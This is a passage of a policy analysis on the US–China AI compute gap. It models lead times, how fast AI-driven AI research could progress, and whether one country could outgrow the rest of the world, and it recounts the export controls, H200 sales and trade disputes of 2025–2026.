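|---|---|---|---|
| Largest US project and merged Chinese project, AI Futures Project scenario | 1.5–2 | 2–3 months | 3–5 months |
| The same, if the US project had 30% of world compute | 3 | 5 months | 8 months |
| Whole countries in 2024, AI Futures Project | 5 | 7 months | 12 months |
| Whole countries now, AI Frontiers | 9–12 | 10–11 months | 16–19 months |
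| Colossus 2 and Horinger data centers, Epoch AI | 14 | 12 months | 20 months |

Anyone who uses a compute ratio to argue for a long lead should therefore explain what would stop China from merging its projects. There are real political and commercial obstacles, but a government that believed a takeoff had begun might well override them.

### Training a model and running it

Merging projects helps China train a leading model but doesn't give it more chips to run the model on. An elevenfold compute advantage shrinks to an 11-month lead in training, but it remains elevenfold for running a finished model, because the number of copies a country can run is proportional to its compute.

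In Dean's forecast, a leading American company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6 percent of its compute. If a Chinese developer stole that model on the day it was finished, the American company would have no lead in capability. But if the developer had an eleventh of the compute and used the same share of it for this purpose, it could run only about 90,000 copies at that speed. The absolute numbers depend heavily on Dean's scenario, but the ratio between the two sides doesn't.

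Heim's RAND commentary applies the same proportion to "virtual employees." Heim estimated in 2025 that the United States had about ten times China's compute and could therefore put ten times as many to work.

A merged project would leave even fewer chips for the rest of China. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China has 15 percent of world compute, and the merged project takes 10 percentage points of that, leaving 5 for every other company, hospital and ministry. The merged project could switch its chips to running the model once training ended, but it would then fall behind on the next one. With so few chips, China would struggle to both get close to the American frontier and use AI widely.

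Chip denial protects the bloc better against being outproduced than against being attacked. Automating an economy or running a large research program takes enormous numbers of copies of a model, but finding one serious flaw in a power grid's software might take very few. A follower that has matched the leader's model can therefore be dangerous even with a small fraction of the leader's compute.

### Where the formula breaks down

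Capability doesn't always rise smoothly with compute. Small language models could hardly write a coherent sentence, and larger ones became useful quite suddenly. When a valuable ability appears at such a threshold, only the leader has it until the follower reaches the same threshold. Between thresholds, the same lead in months may make little practical difference. Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Software has recognized handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and followers catch up because a better model adds almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues note that a tiny advantage can still be decisive in direct contests such as financial trading, where only beating the opponent matters.

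If the leader uses all its chips for a three-month training run, a follower with an eleventh of the compute would need 33 months to match it, assuming neither adds chips, and the result would be obsolete by then. But if the leader uses only a small part of its chips, the follower can match the run by using most of its own. The formula is therefore likely to overstate the lead while the largest runs are small compared with China's total compute, and to understate it once they need more compute than China can assemble.

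Both lower spending and export controls can hold a follower back. The AI Futures Project cited public reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones, and tentatively estimated that the controls made compute about 60 percent more expensive for them. Together these give a compute ratio of 4 × 1.6 = 6.4, or about eight months of lead when G is 15. Only about two of those months come from the higher price. The two-month figure probably understates the effect of the controls, because Chinese companies might have spent much more if they could have bought the best chips freely.

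The leader faces spending limits too. World investment in AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks that developers can't keep quadrupling their compute for long unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. If hardware growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year on both sides, G would be 7.5, and a ratio of 11 would give a lead of 14 months instead of 11. The bloc would be no further ahead in effective compute, but China would take longer to reach the bloc's current level.

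Chip quality affects the ratio. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of world AI compute at 11.5 percent by electrical power but only about 5 percent in H100e, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt. Switching between the two units changes the calculated lead by almost four months. H100e is the better unit, but it probably overstates China's capacity somewhat. Heim estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Even if the two clusters have the same H100e total, the Huawei cluster uses more energy, and its engineers have to divide the work among three times as many chips.

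A chip that a company has bought may not be running yet. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million were in use if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The faster a country is buying chips, the larger the share not yet installed, so sales figures may exaggerate the American advantage. If 40 percent of American chips were waiting to be installed and none of China's were, the true lead would be about two months shorter than the calculated one. If half of China's chips sat unused instead, the ratio would double and the lead would be three months longer.

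## Allowing for AI that does AI research

The formula in the previous section assumes that the follower's effective compute grows at a steady rate. In a takeoff, algorithms might improve many times faster. That could make a lead far more valuable or cut it to a few weeks, depending on why the follower is behind.

### Slow copying and fewer chips

Suppose first that China has as many chips as the bloc but takes six months to copy each new method. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as is normal, China's are 1.7 times less efficient than the bloc's. If AI systems doing the research make algorithms improve five times as fast, a year's progress becomes 3^5, or 243-fold. The same six-month delay then leaves China's algorithms 16 times less efficient, which makes the gap in capability much wider.

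If China gets every new method immediately but has only an eleventh of the bloc's chips, the gap in effective compute stays elevenfold. The bloc's lead in months still shrinks, because China needs less time to increase its effective compute elevenfold. With algorithms improving 243-fold a year and hardware fivefold, G is 1,215, and the lead falls from 11 months to 4.

China probably has both handicaps. If d is the copying delay in years and a is the factor by which algorithms improve each year, the lead is:

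t = (ln(R) + d × ln(a)) / ln(G)

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Gap in algorithms after a six-month delay | Lead from a compute ratio of 11 alone | Lead from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.7-fold | 11 months | 13 months |
| 2 times normal | 3-fold | 8 months | 11 months |
| 5 times normal | 16-fold | 4 months | 9 months |
| 25 times normal | about 900,000-fold | 1 month | 7 months |

As progress speeds up, less of the lead comes from chips. At normal speed, the elevenfold compute advantage provides about 11 months of the 13-month lead. At 25 times normal speed, it provides one month of a seven-month lead, and the rest comes from slow copying. On these assumptions, a bloc that expects a very fast takeoff should worry more about secrecy than about chips.

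The one-month figure is probably too low, because a follower that learns a new method still has to train a model with it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added training time to its forecasting model and found that very fast takeoffs became less likely. More seriously, the calculation takes the speed of research as given, but that speed may depend on chips.

### How chips could speed up research

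Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the speed of algorithmic progress as:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the amount of research labor. The function F combines K and L into one measure of research effort. The exponent φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, λ allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel, and θ is a constant. Once AI can fully replace a human researcher, labor becomes:

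L = H + A × K_inf / c

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute set aside for running AI researchers, and c is the compute one AI researcher needed at the start. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find better algorithms.

An advantage in chips lets the bloc run both more AI researchers and more experiments. If AI does nearly all the research and the bloc has 11 times as many chips for each purpose, its research effort is 11 times China's. Because of λ, its progress would be less than 11 times as fast. With a λ of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, it would be about 3.3 times as fast.

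Even a smaller difference in research speed can lengthen the lead over time. Suppose the bloc's algorithms improve at five times the normal speed and China's at twice the normal speed, and China copies none of the bloc's methods. If the bloc has 11 times as much compute, its lead is about eight months at the start. A year later its algorithms are 27 times better than China's, and the lead has grown to 18 months. But if China could copy every method after six months, the lead would level off at about nine months. The extra research speed that chips provide therefore lengthens the lead very little unless the bloc keeps its methods secret.

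The gap could also widen without any difference in chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much a 1 percent improvement in algorithms speeds up discovery, both directly and by making AI researchers more capable. If discovery speeds up by more than 1 percent, progress accelerates by itself, and whoever has the better algorithms pulls further ahead. If it speeds up by less, progress slows unless developers add people or chips. It slows for the leader first, so the gap narrows.

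Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that progress would accelerate by itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, made research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from models that score 16 points higher than those of February 2025. That is about 9 percent a point (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09), and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They also think the gain per point is rising, so an average since early 2025 could understate how close the newest models are to the threshold.

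Revenue creates a slower feedback loop. Better models earn more money, which pays for more chips. Export controls weaken this loop for Chinese companies, because they can't freely spend their revenue on the best chips.

### Whether experiments hold AI researchers back

The AI Futures Project expects a shortage of compute for experiments to slow AI researchers down severely. In its 2025 model, a research workforce 1,000 times as large, with every member as good as the best human, makes algorithms improve only 25 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, build up a figure close to this in four steps:

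- Researchers who work 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this leaves them with 22 percent of the potential gain, for a speedup of about 7.
- Having 30 times as many of them work in parallel multiplies the speed by 3.
- Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies it by 2.5.
- A workforce of near-identical copies shares the same blind spots, which takes away roughly half.

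The result is 26, with a range from 8 to 139. The inputs are weak. The 22 percent comes from informal polls, which the forecasters adjusted because they thought frontier research needs more compute than most respondents' work. Another method gave 417, which they rejected as too high. In December 2025 the group replaced the whole model with the one described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which predicts a smaller speedup in research before AI can do all the coding. The figure of 25 is best treated as an informed guess.

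If China had four times as much research talent as the United States, that could make up for much of a fivefold shortage of chips, at least while people do the research. The AI Futures Project's conclusion that having two to four times as much talent would hardly matter seems too strong. If 30 times as many researchers triple the speed of research, then four times as many should raise it by roughly half. The forecasters guess that a tenth of the compute leaves 40 percent of the speed, which implies that a fifth of the compute would cut the speed by almost half. Together, these effects put Chinese research at about 80 percent of the American speed.

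Human talent would matter less once AI did the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a leading American company could run 200,000 AI researchers in 2027 on 5 percent of its chips. A few thousand gifted people would hardly help a developer with an eleventh as many AI researchers.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the bottleneck from what AI companies bought. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, or how easily a company can replace compute with labor. Plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other if the elasticity is above 1 (substitutes), but not if it is below 1 (complements). Their data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

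Compute got much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and companies shifted heavily toward it. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes. But the leading models also grew, so an experiment near their size became more expensive even as each operation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help unless the number of experiments also increases.

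The two results have very different implications for a country with talent but few chips. Suppose the leader spends equal amounts on researchers and compute, and the follower has four times as many researchers but an eleventh of the compute. The follower's research effort is then one and a half times the leader's if the elasticity is 2.58, but an eleventh of the leader's if it is zero. The AI Futures Project says that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor. With that ratio, the follower has only 36 percent of the leader's research effort even at the higher elasticity.

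The same number determines how explosive a takeoff can be. If labor can replace compute, AI researchers could set off very fast progress on existing chips, provided that ideas don't become too hard to find. The bloc would gain most, since it could run the most AI researchers. If labor can't replace compute, a follower with few chips can do little research, but the leader also soon runs short of compute for experiments. This slows the leader's takeoff and gives the follower more time to copy methods and build chips. It is therefore hard for the leader to have an explosion on existing chips while a lack of experiments cripples the follower.

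The evidence doesn't settle which case holds. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't matter if it were constant, but a changing ratio could badly distort the second result. The first result is also fragile because another way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

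AIs that do AI research might also find ways to need fewer chips. *When Decades Become Days*, Second Thoughts' critique of the *AI 2027* scenario, describes how a 2,500-fold speedup might come about. The AIs would choose experiments ten times better, learn five times more from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of all experiments, and use 25 times less compute per experiment. Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement, according to the critique. If they proved possible, they would help a follower with few chips at least as much as the leader.

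On the other hand, a follower may benefit less from the methods it copies. Cunningham and colleagues cite findings that training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A method that helps only in huge training runs is of little use to a developer that can't do them. The gap may exist partly because companies with plenty of chips look for methods that suit large runs. Chinese developers have good reason to look for methods that work in smaller runs.

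People may also remain a bottleneck for some time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to be done, with better AI gradually shrinking the share that only people can do. While any such tasks remain, a country with more good researchers has an advantage in them. But the model leaves out the need for experiments, so it can't show whether that advantage would outweigh a shortage of chips.

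### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A lead in AI could also become a lead in economic output. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson starts from the idea that advanced AI and robots would let a country turn output into more labor, which produces more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson writes output at time t as:

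Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is the starting output and k sets the overall speed. With k at 0.01 and two economies that start at 2 and 1, output develops as follows:

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |

If both economies grew exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes would stay at 2. The formula makes the larger economy infinite at time 50, so it can only describe the period before some resource runs short. The smaller economy always reaches a given size 50 units of time after the larger one, so the lag stays constant while the gap in size widens, as with the fixed delay.

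One objection Davidson considers is that countries that trade freely grow as a single unit. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if it went alone, the rest of the world could outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to avoid this. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and Davidson thinks the United States might reach it alone after a takeoff.

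Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Without ASML, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the most advanced lithography machines. Davidson replies that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third, but the larger side would remain larger. Economies that doubled every year or faster would soon make up the loss. A bloc could also avoid the worst losses by separating gradually. This reply is more convincing for a bloc that includes the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea than for the United States alone.

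Davidson takes the spread of technology most seriously. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology invented elsewhere. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, the announcement alone, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing per answer, made similar systems much easier to build. American companies would also compete to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so many of the new robots might be built in countries like Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales.

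Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If the leader's progress became 100 times faster and copying still took months, the copies would be obsolete by the time they were finished. He also expects leaks to become rarer once AIs replace human researchers, because few or no people would know the important secrets and a spy would have no research team to join. He expects the leader's better AI to make its systems harder to hack as well.

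Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline but suspected that they account for only a small part of the spread. A follower can learn a lot from published results and products on sale, and it could use its own AI to study them. Kokotajlo replied that AI six months behind would be far too weak to keep up in a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*. Davidson accepted that this was plausible but expected the follower to get nearly equal AI once rapid software progress ended. If building up industry then took many more years, the follower could still catch up.

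Kokotajlo's argument is strong for methods that stay inside a company but weaker for models the company sells, since customers can learn from their outputs. It also assumes much better security than AI companies have now. In August the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI could not yet protect themselves against current AI agents. Secrecy also wouldn't necessarily keep a leader with few chips ahead. When Kokotajlo imagined Israel six months ahead with 5 percent of the world's compute, he conceded that the United States, with more than ten times as much, would probably catch up quickly.

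Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. Davidson thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended the present chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. They would probably have to restrict access to advanced AI as well as to chips. The allies would also need to trust one another. A bloc with 51 percent of the world economy could outgrow the rest, but a majority within the bloc could then do the same to its partners. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent that.

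### AI research at Anthropic in 2026

The best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high.

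Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Its average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic also gave teams of Claude agents an open AI safety problem: whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

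Judgment is harder to automate. Anthropic found that its best model suggested a better next step 64 percent of the time when researchers had taken a wrong turn, but the models beat researchers who had already chosen well only about 20 percent of the time. Human code review has become a bottleneck, and Anthropic expects that compute would largely set the pace if AI took over the whole process. That prediction supports the case for chip controls, which Anthropic favors, and the company also has a commercial interest in showing how useful its models are.

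By August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In November, METR published an outside investigation and estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR found that Anthropic's models had been gaining points on a combined benchmark score 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

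METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, a pace that Lifland and colleagues put five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold of doubled progress due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this investigation, says she thinks the company has already crossed it.

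Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns so far. This is some evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments will soon stop the acceleration. But the public version of the report leaves out the supporting data, and Anthropic has been adding chips all along, so its experience can't show what would happen to a company whose chip supply wasn't growing.

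None of these studies measured Chinese developers, who use AI to write code and may be speeding up too. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that Chinese models were about seven months behind, close to the six months it had predicted for 2026 in *AI 2027*. At first sight, this suggests that faster American research hasn't widened the gap.

But a backward comparison would barely show such a change. Suppose Chinese developers were seven months behind in October 2025 and kept to their old pace while American ones went 1.9 times as fast. Ten months later, the Chinese developers would need 16 months to reach the current American level (7 + 0.9 × 10). Yet American models would have been at the current Chinese level only about eight months earlier (16 / 1.9), because they advanced so quickly. Benchmark scores are too imprecise to distinguish reliably between a lag of seven months and one of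 eight.

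## Setting the limit on legal chip sales

The compute ratio depends partly on how many chips American companies may sell to China. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, estimates that China has legally bought over 460,000 H100e of foreign AI chips since 2020, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. That is about a sixth of the compute ChinaTalk thinks China can use. About 86 percent of the legal purchases were chips that Nvidia or AMD had designed to stay under a US limit.

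### Chips designed to pass

Officials have to define a limit by something they can measure. A company that wants to keep its Chinese customers will then reduce the measured quantity just enough to meet the limit and keep the rest of the chip as good as it can.

Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia only had to slow the links between chips. In ChinaTalk's figures, the A800 has the same H100e value as the A100, and the H800 has the same value as the H100. Slow links do some harm in training because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results and may sit idle while they wait. But DeepSeek's success with the H800 suggests that good engineers can work around much of this.

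| Chip | Legal sales ended | Chips sold to China | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 (first ban) | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

AMD's chips add about 22,000 H100e.

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia had to cut computing speed itself. The H20 does about 15 percent as many operations a second as the H200, which gives it a TPP of roughly 2,400, half the main threshold. But the rule set no limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 a lot of it.

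Bandwidth matters most for running a finished model. To produce each word, the chip has to read the model's billions of numbers from memory and do a little arithmetic with each. Suppose the model takes up 70 gigabytes and the chip reads 4,000 gigabytes a second. The chip can then produce at most 57 words a second for a single user, and faster arithmetic would not raise that limit. If the chip serves many users at once, each pass through memory produces a word for each of them, so arithmetic speed matters more. It matters most in training, when the chip processes thousands of words in each pass.

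ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running models. If each H20 is worth one H100 for that purpose, China bought the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, nearly seven times the H100e count. In a takeoff, running models includes running AI systems that do research. Developers also run models during training in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. A limit on arithmetic performance alone therefore leaves out much of what would matter in a takeoff.

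### From the H20 ban to the January 2026 rule

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales and made smuggling more attractive. That summer it agreed to let sales resume, but the Chinese government then kept H20s out. On December 8 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, has more than six times the H20's processing power. Trump had refused to approve the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip for the Chinese market, yet the H200 has 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the B30A.

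The government also wanted a share of the money, so the chips travel from Taiwan through the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff before going on to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect on January 15. It left the licensing threshold alone but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The first limit is more than four times the main threshold, and the second covers the quality that the earlier rules had missed in the H20. To qualify for the new review, an exporter has to certify that:

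- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exports won't delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of what American customers have received for use at home.
- The sale doesn't break the rules on military or other barred users.
- The buyer will screen its own customers so that barred organizations can't use the chips remotely. The exporter also has to list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
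- An independent American laboratory will check each shipment in the United States, though it may test only a sample of the chips.

Without these certifications, the presumption of denial still applies. It also still applies to sales to Chinese companies' data centers outside China.

The cap of one half is stricter than it may look. McGuire, writing before the rule came out, calculated the effects of selling China three million H200s in 2026, but the cap would allow that only after American customers had received six million. By McGuire's figures, Nvidia made about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and about half as many in 2024. A fifth of the 2025 chips were Hoppers, the generation that includes the H200. Even if all the 2024 chips and all the 2025 Hoppers had been H200s for American customers, the cap would have started 2026 at about 1.6 million. It will also hardly rise as American developers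 move to newer chips, unless BIS extends the policy to those.

### China's own block

For most of 2026, the Chinese government was the bigger obstacle to H200 sales. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a newsletter essay critical of the controls, reports that Chinese customs agents received instructions in January to stop H200s, and that Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad. Since the US rule favored buyers inside China, a company could hardly satisfy both governments. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

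Washington had approved ten buyers by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of the chips for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should use Chinese chips first for running models. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's US license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which didn't have enough electricity to run them.

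AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the Hong Kong stockpile at about 600,000 H200s in early November. Several large internet companies had managed to get about 10,000 each.

Less than two weeks later the trade stopped. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. Kress gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

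The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Nvidia may have sold some of the chips in an earlier quarter or not yet counted them as sold, or the stockpile may be smaller than Reuters' two anonymous sources believed.

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how these numbers affect the lead. ChinaTalk's total for China is 2.8 million H100e, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and an H200 counts as about one H100e. If China's compute grows by some factor, the compute ratio falls by the same factor.

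| H200s that reach China | Growth in China's compute | Lead lost if G = 15 | Lead lost if G = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (five companies with 10,000 each) | 2% | 2 days | 4 days |
| 200,000 (upper end of Beijing's reported plan) | 7% | 9 days | 2 weeks |
| 600,000 (the reported Hong Kong stockpile) | 21% | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 3 million (McGuire's scenario) | 107% | 3 months | 5 months |

The actual deliveries of 2026 therefore made almost no difference to the national ratio, but they could matter more to a single developer. A developer that trained on 20,000 H100e and received 10,000 H200s would have 50 percent more compute, worth almost two months when G is 15. In McGuire's scenario, four companies have 750,000 H200s each, enough for any of them to build a data center nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

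### Dependence and scarcity

Nvidia, which would profit from selling chips to China, argues that the sales pay for research in the United States and keep Chinese developers writing software for its chips. Moving a program to Huawei's chips takes a lot of rewriting and testing, so few developers will do it while Nvidia chips are easy to buy. Huawei will then have less revenue and fewer users to find faults in its chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

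The research argument is fairly weak while chips are scarce. China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. But McGuire observes that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, so it will find other buyers for most of the chips it doesn't sell to China. The argument would be stronger if the AI boom ended and Nvidia had factory capacity to spare.

McGuire objects to selling chips to China, and argues that they are the one thing it lacks because it already equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity. Three million H200s would give China an amount of compute in 2026 that its own factories could not make in a single year until at least 2028.

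Chinese companies behaved much as McGuire would expect. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which remain banned, cost more than 20 million yuan.

Companies also turned to the RTX PRO 5500, a less powerful graphics card that is the latest chip to comply with the US limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over three million of them, worth more than $35 billion at list price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders this large suggest that the companies are short of compute. But *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders, or 150,000 to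 300,000 cards.

McGuire was probably less right about the Chinese government, whose refusal of H20s McGuire considered almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get something better. Washington then offered the H200, which is six times as powerful, and Beijing still kept most of them out for ten months. The simpler explanation seems to be that Beijing really wanted to stop relying on American suppliers, though it may have been holding out for Blackwell chips.

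The episode is worse for the dependence argument. Beijing let in a few H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tried to reserve the much larger business of running models for Chinese suppliers. It was getting some of the benefit of American chips without becoming very dependent on them.

A supporter of sales could reply that the controls themselves made Beijing so wary. Jordamøn argues that each reversal taught Chinese planners that Washington could cut off the supply again at any time. That is plausible, and the strategy might have worked better in 2022. But the strategy needs a customer who trusts the supply to last, and it is hard to see how Washington could restore that trust after the reversals of 2025.

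Chinese commentary on the halt in shipments partly supports each camp. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites one analyst who expects a long halt to speed up the move to Chinese chips and another who expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to "persist for quite some time," partly because large training clusters cost so much. The second comment is more informative because a state newspaper has every reason to praise domestic chips.

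In a takeoff, Beijing could lift its import block much faster than Washington could reduce China's stock of chips. If Chinese leaders decided that a takeoff had begun, they could let in the chips held in Hong Kong within days, and the United States could not recall them. A bloc that wants to deny China compute in an emergency therefore has to stop the chips before they are exported.

American policy was moving in that direction by the end of 2026. Huang resigned in November amid a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possible chip diversion. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Nvidia and Huang had been key drivers of the argument for selling, and that the scandal had put that argument in question (AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). The scandal has no bearing on whether the argument is correct, but it removed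 the best-known advocate of sales. At the end of the month Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said that the next generation of chips would face stricter procedures, and that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

### Rare earths and the trade truce

China can also retaliate against new controls by withholding rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, lasers and many other components. It refines most of the world's supply, and it began restricting exports of some of these metals in April 2025.

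At the end of that September, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Without such a rule, a company on the Entity List can try to buy through a subsidiary that isn't on it. In October, China greatly widened its rare earth controls and added some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then met in South Korea, and each government suspended its new measure for a year. By suspending the Affiliates Rule after about six weeks, Washington gave up a useful tool against evasion, but it kept its limits on chips.

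Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the Affiliates Rule until January 10, 2027, and China extended its pause to the same day. In *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, Fitzgerald (2026) describes this as a formal extension of the trade truce ahead of another meeting between the two presidents.

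A week later, Washington tested the truce with a rule against Chinese use of advanced American chips in data centers abroad. The administration was divided over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) pointedly attributes it to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Trump said one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup."

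China's Commerce Ministry objected on November 17 and threatened countermeasures if the two governments didn't resolve the matter. Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their third summit of the year. According to the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI. But Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

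Beijing soon had an easy opportunity to retaliate, because its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics, was due to end on November 27. On November 24, it extended the suspension to January 27, according to Wang (2026), in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*.

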